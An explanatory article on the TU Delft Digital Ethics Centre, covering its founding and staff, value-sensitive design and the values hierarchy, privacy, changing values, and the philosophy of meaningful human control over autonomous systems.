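# The TU Delft Digital Ethics Centre: value-sensitive design and AI governance

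## What the centre is and where it came from

The TU Delft Digital Ethics Centre, or Delft Digital Ethics Centre (DDEC), is a research centre at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. Its philosophers and engineers study the ethics of artificial intelligence and other digital technology, and work with companies and public agencies that use it. Jeroen van den Hoven, professor of ethics and technology at Delft, started the centre in May 2022. In March 2025 the World Health Organization (WHO) made it a collaborating centre on AI for health governance.

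The centre exists because people can agree that an algorithm should be fair and still not know what to build. TU Delft's *Delft Digital Ethics Centre* describes the task as translating ethical values into design requirements that engineers, policy makers and regulators can use. A design requirement is a property a system must have, stated precisely enough that someone can build it and test for it.

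Three lines of theoretical research support the centre's applied projects. The first covers methods for identifying values, checking that a technology embodies them, and deciding what to do when they conflict or change. The second concerns particular moral values, for instance when a system counts as fair, or who is accountable when software plays a central part in a decision. The third concerns what the centre's researchers call epistemic values, which relate to knowledge. It covers when a user may rely on what a system reports and what a citizen needs to know to contest an automated decision. These questions matter to ethics because, for example, a doctor who cannot tell whether to trust an algorithm cannot use it responsibly.

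### The launch and the people

The centre opened on 16 May 2022, according to TU Delft's *News & Events* page. At the launch, TU Delft set it practical questions, including whether transparency means the same thing in the pharmaceutical industry as in recruitment, and how the Netherlands can avoid another *toeslagenaffaire*, the scandal in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud.

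The first partner van den Hoven named was UWV, the Dutch employee insurance agency, which wanted help in collecting and interpreting data responsibly. Six weeks before the launch, TU Delft had reported his appointment as chair of UWV's new data ethics committee. He also announced work with banks that hoped to use AI to spot suspicious transactions without sacrificing privacy or equal treatment. Both collaborations were still plans at that stage.

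Van den Hoven is the scientific director. In December 2024, TU Delft's *Our Team* page listed Catholijn Jonker, who works on interactive intelligence and automated negotiation, as co-director and Stefan Buijsman as managing director. It also listed a core team of seventeen researchers and about twenty affiliates from elsewhere in the university. WHO's biographical page, *Professor Jeroen van den Hoven*, still listed him as scientific director in June 2026, and there is no public sign that Buijsman has left his post.

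Buijsman, also a co-founder, studied computer science and philosophy in Leiden and finished a doctorate in the philosophy of mathematics in Stockholm at age 20, according to TU Delft's *Dr. S.N.R. (Stefan) Buijsman*. A popular book on AI then led him to research the philosophy of AI. He is mainly interested in explainability, meaning what users need to know about how an algorithm reaches its results, and he draws on epistemology and the philosophy of science to formulate requirements for AI tools. He told Delta, the university's news outlet, that he works on the theoretical question of what we want from AI systems and develops new tools with the people who build them.

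In June 2025, ethicists from the University of Luxembourg visited the centre to discuss joint research. The Delft speakers showed the range of the centre's work, covering medical AI, moral responsibility for harm done by automated systems, manipulative interface design, and reasons to demand explanations even from accurate systems, according to the University of Luxembourg's *ULIDE meets DDEC to explore BeNeLux collaboration on Digital Ethics* (2025).

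### Value-sensitive design

The method behind the centre's work, value-sensitive design, began in the United States. It takes account of human values throughout the design of a technology. Batya Friedman developed it with colleagues in human–computer interaction. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, dates its start to the 1980s, while Friedman's own Value Sensitive Design Lab at the University of Washington dates it to the 1990s. Friedman published an article titled "Value-sensitive design" in 1996.

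Its starting point is that a technology's features make some values easier to realise and others harder, so technologies are not neutral. Friedman, Kahn and Borning give the example of video links between offices. A blurred picture protects the privacy of the person at the desk, while a sharp one shows colleagues who is in and what they are doing. Whoever chooses the picture quality settles a conflict between two values, even if nobody notices it. Their paper, *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, defines a value broadly as "what a person or group of people consider important in life", which includes friendship, clean air and morning tea.

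The method consists of three kinds of investigation, which designers repeat, revising each in light of the others. In conceptual investigations, they work out whom the design affects, including "indirect stakeholders" who never interact with the system, and what the values at stake mean. In empirical investigations, they use interviews, surveys, experiments and observation to find out how people understand and rank those values, and whether people behave as they say they do. In technical investigations, they study how existing mechanisms help or hinder a value, or design new ones.

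An early project on web cookies, the small files that a website stores on a visitor's computer, went through all three. Friedman and her collaborators began with the concept of informed consent. They settled on five criteria for it, drawn partly from the rules that protect human subjects in research: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. They then examined how Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer had changed over five years from 1995. The browsers had improved, but in 1999 they still accepted every cookie by default and did not tell users how a given cookie might harm or benefit them.

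So the group redesigned the Mozilla browser. Each new cookie now appeared as a coloured entry in a sidebar, with third-party cookies in red. Clicking an entry opened more information and controls. Evaluations during this work led the group to add a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, because people who are asked for consent too often stop paying attention and accept or refuse by rote. An empirical result had changed the working definition of the value, and this is the main reason for repeating the investigations instead of doing each once.

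*Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop* (Friedman, Harbers and colleagues, 2021) describes the example as a proof of concept. It showed that designers can spell out a value and use it to criticise existing systems and build something new, at a time when many people said this could not be done. It did not test whether the method yields better technology than ordinary design.

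### What Delft added

Design for Values, the Delft version of the approach, differs first in what it counts as a value. In the Delft sense, a value is something that people have good reason to value, whether or not they do. Van de Poel observes that some people think it important to treat others worse because of their race, gender or age, and that this does not make discrimination morally valuable. Designers should therefore still ask the people affected what matters to them, but they cannot accept the answers without examining them. Van de Poel proposes that the participants examine the stated values together and stay open to moral values nobody has mentioned, rather than leaving the decision to the designers or their clients.

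The second difference is what Delft researchers do with a value once people have settled on it. Values are too general to guide a design directly, so the researchers translate them into norms and then into design requirements. A norm states more specifically what it means to respect or pursue a value in a particular setting. For example, one norm for privacy is that an employer should not receive what a patient has told a doctor. Van de Poel arranges values, norms and design requirements in a diagram called a values hierarchy.

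Van den Hoven supplied the philosophical case for working this way. Brey (2009) places Friedman's value-sensitive design within computer science, not ethics, whereas van den Hoven, in *Values, Design and Information Technology*, presents it as a way of doing ethics. In the introduction to *Designing in Ethics*, he complains that moral philosophers have spent too much time choosing between options that someone else has fixed. Faced with a choice between A and B, they weigh the considerations on each side and pick one. He wants them to also ask whether someone could create an option C that meets all the moral requirements at once.

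Van den Hoven illustrates this with a polluted river. Many people each dump a little waste into it. No single contribution does any harm, but together they ruin the drinking water, and it is hard to say who is to blame. Instead of arguing about how to divide the responsibility, one can pass an enforceable law against dumping, which creates a new duty and makes each person answerable for breaking it. Affordable water treatment would help too. He sees the same pattern in the conflict between security and privacy, where certain technologies let people benefit from information systems without having their privacy violated. He adds that design does not replace moral analysis, because someone still has to say what the requirements are and whether the new option meets them.

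In a review of the book, Norbert Paulo was not convinced that this amounts to a new development in ethics, and wondered whether it might be merely a mixture of applied ethics and political philosophy concerned with institutions. His doubt has some basis. Van den Hoven himself credits John Rawls with the idea that principles of justice can serve as requirements for the design of institutions, and he cites several political theorists who built on it. The extension to databases, software and other engineered things is more distinctive, together with the insistence on requirements that an engineer can check.

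Delft's approach also overlaps with Seattle's. Friedman and colleagues had already asked whether moral values should override other kinds. Van den Hoven and Jonker were among Friedman's co-authors on the eight grand challenges, which came out of a week-long workshop in Leiden in 2016 with 41 researchers from three continents. Seattle's Value Sensitive Design Lab in turn included Delft's values hierarchy among the new methods in the second edition of its standard textbook, published in 2026.

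### Responsible innovation and the older institutions

Responsible innovation, the policy idea that made van den Hoven known outside philosophy, is also about creating better options. In his 2013 definition, quoted in KIVI's *Value Sensitive Design*, an innovation yields previously unknown physical, conceptual or institutional designs that expand the set of feasible ways to solve moral problems. Van den Hoven (2021), in *Responsible Innovation*, describes it more plainly as solving large social problems with new functions that do not create new problems or worsen old ones, while keeping within the law and ethical principles.

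*Responsible Innovation in brief*, a paper hosted by TU Delft, traces this sense of the term to a programme of the Dutch Research Council (NWO) around 2006. Van den Hoven founded the programme and chaired it until 2016. Fondazione Bassetti reported after a 2011 conference in The Hague that the council had funded it since 2008 and planned to spend about €12 million. The programme paid for research that considered ethics from the start of a project, partly for practical reasons. NWO (2016) argued that early attention to ethical and social questions can prevent later trouble and the need for complicated changes. According to Maastricht University's *NWO call for responsible innovation MVI*, applicants in 2016 had to form teams that spanned the humanities, social sciences and natural sciences and included at least one private partner. The centre's approach closely resembles this, with philosophers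 and engineers working together on a problem that an outside organisation brings to them.

Van den Hoven had meanwhile helped to build a national community for the subject. From 2007 to 2013 he was the founding scientific director of the Centre for Ethics and Technology, a joint centre of the three Dutch technical universities at Delft, Eindhoven and Twente. It became the 4TU.Centre for Ethics and Technology when Wageningen joined. The 4TU centre trains doctoral students, and in 2026 it was still running a conference with the Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies programme, which Philip Brey of Twente leads. The programme covers technologies that unsettle the moral concepts people use to judge them. Buijsman helped to write the introduction to its 2023 book, and the programme's subject overlaps with the Digital Ethics Centre's interest in changing values and in revising concepts, known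 as conceptual engineering.

The approach has its own institute at Delft, the Delft Design for Values Institute, which covers much more than digital technology. Its groups in 2026 dealt with education, justice and mental well-being, among other things. Van den Hoven was its scientific director when it announced *Designing in Ethics* (Delft Design for Values Institute, 2017). AiTech, another Delft programme, contributed a researcher more than a set of ideas. TU Delft's *Stefan Buijsman*, a page for online students, lists Buijsman as a researcher there. The TU Delft AI Labs and the Dutch ELSA Labs, which deal with the ethical, legal and societal aspects of AI, are related initiatives, though TU Delft mentioned neither when it announced the centre.

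Much of the theory appeared in publications that van den Hoven edited. He is the founding editor-in-chief of *Ethics and Information Technology*, which published the eight grand challenges. The *Handbook of Ethics, Values, and Technological Design* (van de Poel, van den Hoven and Vermaas, 2015) covers the sources, theory and applications of the approach for designers, policy makers and ethicists. *Designing in Ethics* (2017), which van den Hoven edited with Seumas Miller and Thomas Pogge, presents the philosophical argument for the approach.

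Much of the work that people associate with the Digital Ethics Centre is therefore older than the centre, or comes from the wider ethics and philosophy of technology section at Delft. TU Delft describes two decades of work on design and ethics, most of it from before the centre existed. Van de Poel published the values hierarchy in 2013, nine years before the launch, and is an affiliated researcher, not a member of the core team. The Delft account of meaningful human control, the kind of control that leaves people morally responsible for what an automated system does, also predates 2022. These ideas should be credited to the philosophers who developed them, and the centre should be credited only with what its staff have done since the launch.

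## Turning values into design requirements

### The values hierarchy

Van de Poel's values hierarchy is a way of turning a value such as privacy into something a programmer can build. Designers have to decide what the value means (conceptualisation) and then what it requires in the setting they are designing for (specification).

How a team conceptualises a value already makes a large difference to the design. Van de Poel gives the example of a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little personal data as possible, store them anonymously and delete them after a while. If privacy means control, the app may collect much more, but it needs a database of what each user has agreed to share and screens where users can change their minds. On a third conception, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's "contextual integrity", information should flow only where the norms of its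 setting allow, so someone has to establish those norms in advance and build them into the app.

Specification turns a value into norms and those norms into requirements. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (Aizenberg and van den Hoven, 2020) illustrates this with privacy. The people involved in a project might decide that privacy requires informed consent, confidentiality and a right to erasure. For consent, they might then require a positive opt-in, so that the system processes nobody's data without explicit permission. For confidentiality, they might require homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data without decrypting them. An engineer can check whether a system has either feature.

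Each item in the hierarchy is there "for the sake of" the one above it, which can mean four things. The lower item may be a means to the higher one, as encryption is to confidentiality. It may be a goal that contributes to a larger goal, as confidentiality contributes to privacy. It may only make the higher item possible, as a readable settings page does for consent. Or it may remove an obstacle to the higher item, as a ban on pre-ticked boxes does. Designers need to know which relation they are claiming, because a system can have a readable settings page and still have users who never give meaningful consent.

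None of these links is a logical deduction, so people can dispute them. Van de Poel asks that the norms be a fitting response to the value and that together they be sufficient, and both points are open to disagreement. A doctor might object that erasure makes little sense in a hospital, where old records save lives. The hierarchy does not settle the dispute, but people can use it to see which link they disagree about. Designers can also build the hierarchy from the bottom up, by asking what an existing feature is for, and so find a value that nobody had stated.

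The method takes time. When van de Poel helped people in Amsterdam try it on Tada, a set of values for the responsible use of data, inviting every interest group seemed likely to take a lot of work. The Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy* suggests that a smaller group could apply the method if it kept a proper record, so that others could hold it to account.

Computer scientists have tried to make the lowest level of the hierarchy more precise. *Governance by Glass-Box* (2019) confines the lowest requirements to a system's inputs and outputs, which an observer can check without understanding the algorithm. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) adds a formal specification to each ethical goal, including one for consent to having vital signs measured. Such work removes ambiguity from the final step, but choosing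 the norms still requires judgement.

### A recent example: well-being on social media

In *Translating the value of well-being into design features of social media platforms*, Figueroa, Marin and colleagues (2026) applied the hierarchy to well-being, a value much harder to work with than privacy. The Delft researchers started from a published review that distinguishes 24 conceptions of mental well-being. They then interviewed six experts and held a focus group with six users aged 18 to 25. Because people find it hard to judge hypothetical features, the group discussed Dime, a new platform marketed as good for well-being.

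The researchers listened for norms, meaning what participants wanted a platform to do, and inferred their values from those. They did not ask participants to name their values, since few people talk that way. They arrived at 13 conceptions, including connection, authenticity, autonomy and control.

Authenticity illustrates how a value is translated into norms and then into design requirements. One participant never posted some favourite photographs because they were not "Instagram worthy". From such remarks, the researchers derived two norms: a platform should promote sincere expression and encourage people to share genuine content. They then considered several requirements: remove the visible counts of likes and comments, remove filters that beautify faces, or have users post pictures on the spot, as the app BeReal does with its two-minute window. The first two had drawbacks. Participants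 did not think likes were bad in themselves, only that it was wrong to post for the sake of getting them, and removing filters could take away much of the fun.

Autonomy led to a similar correction. A pop-up that interrupts everyone after five minutes of scrolling might help people control their use, but it might just annoy them. Participants preferred reminders that users could switch on and word themselves.

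The hierarchy can therefore turn a vague value into a list of features, and users' objections can change the list. The researchers did not build or test the features, so their effect on well-being is unknown. The researchers also did not hear from the people affected by the current bans on social media. Their "adolescent" participants had a mean age of 24, and four of the six were university students.

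### Four reasons to protect personal data

In *Information Technology, Privacy, and the Protection of Personal Data*, van den Hoven (2009) asks why anyone should protect personal data, rather than defining privacy or choosing between conceptions of it. He avoids a definition because engineers must make decisions about personal data every day, whereas philosophers' decades of disagreement over the definition of knowledge have done little practical harm. His question is like asking why people protect nuclear reactors, babies and bird sanctuaries, which they do for different reasons and in different ways.

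One reason to protect personal data is to prevent harm. The Nazis used the well-organised Dutch population register to find and deport Jews. Van den Hoven thinks it would be strange to say that they violated the Jews' privacy, because they used badly protected data to do something far worse. Preventing such harm requires limits on who can access identifying information, and it is a reason against central databases.

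The remedy for unequal bargaining over data is transparency and fair terms of trade rather than secrecy. Shoppers who pay at a till also hand over information about the purchase, often without knowing what that information is worth or what they have agreed to.

Van den Hoven takes his idea of informational injustice from the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who holds that different spheres of life distribute their goods by different rules. Medical care should go to those who need it and political office to those who win elections, and money should buy neither. Information also belongs to spheres with their own rules. Patients rarely mind when doctors use their records to treat people, but they do mind when a mortgage lender sees them. They might object even to a use that benefits them, such as a librarian who knows their cholesterol level recommending a book of low-fat recipes. In a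 hospital, the corresponding design requirement is an authorisation matrix, a table of who may do what with which data. A programmer can implement its rules, for example that the janitor can't print patient records and the nurse can't alter a laboratory result.

The remaining reason is moral autonomy, people's freedom to shape their own lives and characters without others deciding from stored data who they are. Aizenberg and van den Hoven later applied this to the workplace, arguing that employees who cannot contest an algorithm's rating of them have to imitate its model of a good employee to do well. Protecting them requires a justification they can understand and a procedure for challenging the rating.

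The division matters because a design can address one reason and not another. An employee who sells their medical records to an employer at a fair price has no complaint about the bargain, but the records have still moved from a medical setting into the workplace, which a consent button alone would not prevent.

It also widens the range of data that need protection. European law at the time covered information about an identified or identifiable person. Van den Hoven points out that a file on "the owner of a blue Ford" in a certain postcode can grow for years without naming anybody, until one more fact identifies the person. He would protect such files from the start.

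The weak point is how to draw the boundaries between spheres. Van den Hoven himself says the idea is "practically empty" without an account of them. He proposes to draw them case by case as lists of permitted and forbidden actions, which record each decision precisely but don't justify it.

### Conflicts and moral overload

Most designs have to serve several values, which can conflict. A lighter car uses less energy but has less room for safety equipment. Designers can put both values on one scale and look for the best total, as cost–benefit analysis does, or set a minimum for each and accept any design that meets both minimums. Van de Poel adds that they can return to the hierarchy and specify one of the values differently, or invent something that removes the conflict.

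Van den Hoven, Gert-Jan Lokhorst and van de Poel made the moral case for invention in a 2012 paper on engineering and moral overload, the condition of having more obligations than one can fulfil. TU Delft's *Dilemma of Moral Overload* describes an agent who ought to do A and ought to do B but cannot do both. If the agent does A, the unmet obligation to do B leaves what philosophers call a moral residue, such as regret or a duty to make amends. The three philosophers derive from this a second-order duty to change the world so that one can do both next time. This is the reasoning behind van den Hoven's search for an option C.

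The idea doesn't help someone who has to choose today. *Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic* applies it to governments that had to both trace infected people and respect their privacy, and adds that many dilemmas result from earlier decisions, such as cuts to healthcare budgets. In those cases, better foresight would have helped more than better technology. Van de Poel also concedes that a preference for technical solutions can draw attention away from the real problems and towards solvable ones.

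Conflicts between people need different treatment from conflicts between values. A negotiated compromise may simply reflect who has the most power, and future generations cannot take part in the negotiation. Van de Poel instead hopes that people who disagree about values can still agree on a set of requirements, each for their own reasons.

### Which values belong at the top

The hierarchy starts from a value, so a mistake in that value affects everything below it. Noëmi Manders-Huits objected in 2011 that value-sensitive design lacks an ethical theory for deciding which values count, and Naomi Jacobs and Alina Huldtgren later made the same objection. *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* summarises the complaints that practitioners claim a moral authority they have not earned, treat what people value as what people ought to value, and cannot justify their trade-offs.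 *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design*, from March 2026, also finds the method poorly equipped to separate defensible values from users' preferences.

The social media example shows why this matters. Figueroa and colleagues chose not to start from a theory of well-being, and they ranked conceptions of it partly by how often participants mentioned them. Those counts are evidence of what is on people's minds, but they don't show what matters most morally.

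Delft's answer, as described earlier, is that a value is what people have reason to value, and that participants should examine their stated values together. Van de Poel declines to commit the method to a single moral theory. He notes that other critics accuse it of the opposite fault, assuming universal values, and takes this as a sign that designers have to work amid moral disagreement. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* offers some empirical support for using several theories, reporting that different ethical theories led people to see a technology from different perspectives. Still, Delft's answer separates values from preferences only in principle. If participants deliberate carefully and still disagree, they need a further standard, which the method does not supply.

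Aizenberg and van den Hoven start from dignity, freedom, equality and solidarity, which they take from the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union, so their starting point does not depend on who takes part in the design. They put dignity at the top, with freedom, equality, solidarity and the right to life beneath it, followed by more familiar aims such as privacy, transparency, safety and non-discrimination. They treat these rights as moral values rather than settled law, so the resulting requirements can go beyond what a court would demand.

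The people affected then have to say what the values mean in their situation, through interviews, imagined scenarios and prototypes. The designers should notice when someone falls silent, and should ask what an activity is for before automating it. A university might replace its academic counsellors with software that recommends courses to match a student's grades and specialisation. The software could do that well, but a counsellor also draws out interests the student had not considered and gives support when the student is anxious. If no available design respects the values sufficiently, the hierarchy shows which right would be compromised, and the designers should conclude that AI should not be used there, just as regulators already reject cars and bridges that fail certification.

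The Charter gives the top of the hierarchy political legitimacy within the EU, which is more than a workshop can offer. It does not justify those values philosophically, and the two authors accept that other societies may choose differently. They also leave open who selects the participants, how to recognise a consensus, and whether an outside body should certify the process. These gaps are serious, since whoever chooses the participants has much influence over what "privacy" ends up requiring.

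### When a system embodies a value

Some philosophers think the idea of designing values into technology is confused. Joseph Pitt, for example, denies that technologies can carry values; he holds that people have values and use tools to pursue them. Van de Poel replies with a definition he developed with Peter Kroes, under which an artefact embodies a value if its designers made it to serve that value and if, because they did so, using it properly does serve the value.

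An object embodies a value only if it was designed to serve that value and does serve it. A sea dike embodies safety because engineers built it to prevent floods and it prevents them. A bread knife can kill, but it does not embody killing because nobody designed it for that purpose. A badly made pacemaker does not embody well-being because its designers aimed at the patient's well-being but did not achieve it.

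The definition separates three kinds of values that people often confuse. Intended values are those designers aim for, embodied values are those they successfully build in, and realised values are those that result from use. For example, a single fatal crash does not prove that a self-driving car's design is unsafe, since the circumstances may have been exceptional. Designers can also use the distinction to choose a remedy. If the design embodies the intended value but the results are poor, they can start by changing how people use it, but if it never embodied the value, they have to redesign it.

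Unintended effects are hard for this view to handle. Suppose a recommender system steadily pushes users into echo chambers, although nobody wanted that. On van de Poel's definition, the system does not embody untruth, because no designer aimed at it. He answers that once such an effect keeps occurring, the designers have a duty to design against it, and that the system meanwhile fails to embody a positive value. Michael Klenk would look at the actions a technology makes available instead of its designers' intentions. This is more practical for auditors, who can study what a system allows people to do more easily than what its makers intended.

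Van de Poel's disagreement with Pitt is partly verbal. Van de Poel does not attribute beliefs or moral agency to a dike. He needs to claim only that design makes some outcomes more likely than others, which someone who reserves the word "value" for people can accept. He makes the same claim in reply to critics who say that use, not design, determines which values a technology realises.

Learning systems create a harder problem because they continue to change after the designers have finished. A system that was once fair may adapt until it no longer is, which van de Poel calls "disembodying" a value. He therefore looks beyond the algorithm to the people, institutions and technical rules around it. Designers can prevent the system from altering some of those rules, and humans have to monitor the results and redesign when necessary. *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, a later work by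 van de Poel, argues against relying on machines with their own moral reasoning, and for "meta-values" to guide how AI systems evolve under human control.

### Values that change

A system that stays the same can stop meeting people's values because those values change. Van de Poel's *Design for value change* (2018) classifies such changes. A new value may emerge, as sustainability did in the late twentieth century, or an existing one may become relevant to a technology for the first time. People may also rank values differently or understand one of them in a new way. Finally, a change in materials may create new requirements for the same value. A plastic ship, for example, needs different specifications from a steel one to be safe.

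Designers cannot predict every change in values, but they can make systems adaptable, flexible or robust. Engineers can modify an adaptable system later, people can use a flexible one in new ways without modifying it, and a robust one continues to work acceptably as values shift. According to TU Delft's *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?*, truth and the prevention of harm did not guide social media platforms' decisions about which messages to allow until fake news and polarisation had spread.

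Olya Kudina, a philosopher at Delft, studies the possibility that technology changes the values people use to judge it, which philosophers call technomoral change. She and Peter-Paul Verbeek examined online discussions of Google Glass, the spectacles with a built-in camera and display, while the product was still new. People worried about being recorded, but they also felt that the device intruded on them when it was not recording. Privacy had come to include the space around a person as well as information about them. A hierarchy that specified privacy only as data protection would have left out this second concern.

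Kudina and Verbeek connect this to David Collingridge's dilemma, in which a technology is easy to change early on, when its effects are unknown, but difficult to change once they are clear. As a modest kind of anticipation, they suggest studying how people reinterpret their values when they first encounter a technology. This complicates van de Poel's advice, because if a product can reshape moral standards, its users' eventual acceptance is weak evidence that the design was good. Someone also has to decide which changes in values to accommodate and which to resist.

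### Whether the method changes products

There is little evidence that any of this changes finished products. *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* (Cociancig and Heuer, 2026) reviewed 37 studies that applied value-sensitive design to AI. Of these, 34 included a conceptual investigation and 21 included all three kinds, but only one reported repeating any of them, although repetition is supposed to be central to the method. The reviewers also found that most accounts of how values were turned into requirements were vague and subjective. They excluded studies that modified the method, which may leave out some Delft work, and they could not see companies' unpublished work. No evaluation from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared products made with the method against similar products made without it.

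Van de Poel knows of few good examples in which designers handled several values throughout a project and someone then systematically evaluated the result. He also writes that there are no good methods for validating that a design embodies the values its makers intended. This matters because his own definition of embodied value depends on such validation.

Another difficulty is that designers may lack the power to act on ethical conclusions. *Ethics and Values in Design*, a review of the wider literature, finds that many writers assume designers are free to do so. In a company, the people who draw up a values hierarchy may not control the budget or the business model. Figueroa and colleagues suggest that better features could win users' trust and give a platform a competitive edge, but they recommend removing likes and filters from platforms whose business depends on engagement.

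Outside pressure may do more. In March 2026, Verfassungsblog's *Towards a Legal Concept of Digital Well-Being* (2026) reported that a US jury had held Meta and YouTube liable for addictive features. A month earlier, the European Commission had issued preliminary findings against TikTok over infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications. A values hierarchy lists design features like these at the bottom, but here courts and regulators were demanding the change.

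## Keeping humans in control and responsible

### Responsibility gaps and autonomous weapons

However carefully designers turn values into requirements, someone still has to answer for what the finished system does. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that there may be no such person when the system is a machine that learns. Its makers and users may be unable to predict or control what it does, so it would be unfair to blame either of them for any harm it causes. Matthias called this a responsibility gap.

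The problem became political with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once launched. Campaigners feared that nobody would answer for an unlawful killing and doubted that robots could tell civilians from combatants. Many also thought it wrong in principle to let a machine decide whether a person dies. Article 36, a British campaign group, summed up these concerns in a demand for "meaningful human control". Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the phrase to the group's 2013 report on British weapons. A year later it was central to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. The principle won wide support, but engineers and policy makers had no detailed account of what it required.

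Not everyone accepts that responsibility gaps exist or matter. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that moral responsibility is flexible enough to cover new technologies, and Peter Königs asked in 2022 why a gap, if one occurred, would be bad. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci offered a partial answer in 2021 by dividing the responsibility gap into four problems. A culpability gap arises when a system causes harm and nobody deserves blame for it. A gap in moral accountability arises when people cannot explain their actions to one another, for instance because they followed an algorithm they did not understand. A gap in public accountability arises when citizens cannot get such an explanation from officials. A gap in active responsibility can exist before any harm occurs, when the people who build or use a system do not know what they should prevent, or lack the means or motivation to prevent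 it.

Königs's question is hardest to answer for culpability, because victims can receive compensation and engineers can fix faults even if no one deserves blame. It is easier to answer for the other three. For example, a family wrongly accused of benefit fraud needs an explanation whether or not an official is at fault. Santoni de Sio's 2024 book, *Human Freedom in the Age of AI*, extends the concern from responsibility to freedom at work, in daily life and in politics.

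### From guidance control to tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) base their account of control on compatibilism, a view from the philosophy of free will. Compatibilists hold that people can be responsible for what they do even if their actions have ordinary causes, such as genes and upbringing. Responsibility depends on what kind of process produced the action, so handing a decision to a machine need not destroy it, as it would seem to if responsibility required a special human power to escape causation.

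John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza say that people have guidance control over an action when the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. A process responds to reasons if, in a broad enough range of circumstances, a strong reason to act differently would lead the person to do so. Someone with severe agoraphobia may fail this test, because they can see that a person in the street needs help and still be unable to go out. The process is a person's own if they see its effects in the world and accept that others may react to them. People who settle a serious matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin, because they chose that method, whereas victims of brainwashing did not choose the process behind their actions.

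Fischer and Ravizza's account of guidance control concerns one person's mind. The Delft philosophers add a premise from work on the "extended mind", that a decision process can extend beyond the head. A commander who uses an autonomous weapon to carry out a decision acts partly through the weapon. The conditions for guidance control should therefore apply to the person and the machine together.

Responsiveness to reasons becomes the tracking condition, which requires the system's behaviour to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Ownership becomes the tracing condition, which requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to see that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects.

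The extension to machines is the premise most open to doubt. In the original theory, the person who has the reasons also owns the process. In the Delft version, a car might track the reasons of the legislators who wrote the traffic rules, while only an engineer understands the car. It is not obvious that the engineer is then responsible for the car's behaviour in the way people are responsible for their own acts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly address this problem by appealing to institutions, because they hold that a person's responsibility also depends on the duties attached to their position.

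### Testing the conditions

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make tracking more precise by borrowing from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A system tracks a fact only if it would also have given the right answer had the fact been different. If a commander relies on a sensor to detect children near a target, the sensor must report children when they are there and not when they are absent. The weapon must also track the commander's reasons, so that it would hold fire if the reason for attacking disappeared.

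A classifier that sorts photographs of huskies and wolves shows why the condition refers to what would have happened in different circumstances. Most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, and the classifier learned to detect snow. The computer scientists who built it introduced this flaw on purpose, to test whether explanations would help people notice it. The classifier can do well on similar pictures, but it would label a husky in snow a wolf, so it does not track the difference between the animals. A high test score is therefore weak evidence of control unless the testers also vary the circumstances.

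Tracing means following responsibility back to an earlier moment. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is responsible because they chose to drink knowing they would drive. If someone had secretly drugged the driver's tea, that person would be responsible instead.

Responsibility for an accident involving a complex machine can fall on many people. Airline pilots, for example, normally defer to collision-avoidance systems in a split-second emergency. Van den Hoven argues that pilots should check beforehand whether the system will let them do what they ought to do, or have someone check it for them. A pilot who neglects this and ends up locked into a fatal manoeuvre may be responsible for the crash. However, pilots have to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of those people failed in their duty, the responsibility may lie with them. Designers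 also have a duty to build systems that users can check without undue difficulty.

Tracing can fail even when everyone means well. For example, programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business, while commanders accept responsibility for its use but overestimate what it can do. No single person then has all the necessary understanding, which creates a responsibility gap. The remedy in this case is training, because a law that made commanders responsible would not correct their misunderstanding of the weapon.

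The two philosophers argue that meaningful human control is necessary for a morally acceptable system but not sufficient. A commander might knowingly use a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war to carry out an unlawful attack. They count this weapon as being under meaningful human control, because it does what the commander wants and the commander is plainly culpable.

They also don't specify whose reasons a system should track, except that the reasons must be human. They suggest that a self-driving car should track the traffic rules and some unwritten conventions of the road, but not an individual driver's interpretation of them. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, finds a further ambiguity between motivating reasons, which actually move someone to act, and normative reasons, which really count in favour of an action. Veluwenkamp argues that a system must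 track normative reasons, because one that served whatever its user wanted would be morally problematic.

This is an improvement, but it seems to change the verdict on the unlawful attack. The commander had no good reason to attack, so the weapon would no longer satisfy the tracking condition, although the commander is still to blame. That is awkward for a theory meant to match control with responsibility. Veluwenkamp also points out that tracking can help settle who is responsible only if different people have different reasons. This requirement puts the theory in conflict with many forms of consequentialism, which give everyone the same reason to bring about the best outcome.

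Sometimes a person's reasons do not settle what to do. A recruiter may find one applicant more inventive and another more reliable, with nothing to show which quality should count for more. Kozlovski (2025) argues in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that such cases are a problem for both tracking and tracing. If the recruiter's reasons favour neither applicant, a system that picks one is not simply following those reasons.

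### Why a human in the loop is not enough

Keeping a "human in the loop", a person who must approve what the machine does, is a common proposal, but it may not give that person real control. An operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop but lacks the information to make a decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can also control a system from a distance, through its design, its rules and its surroundings. A car that cannot safely deal with cyclists could remain under meaningful human control if it drove only in lanes separate from them.

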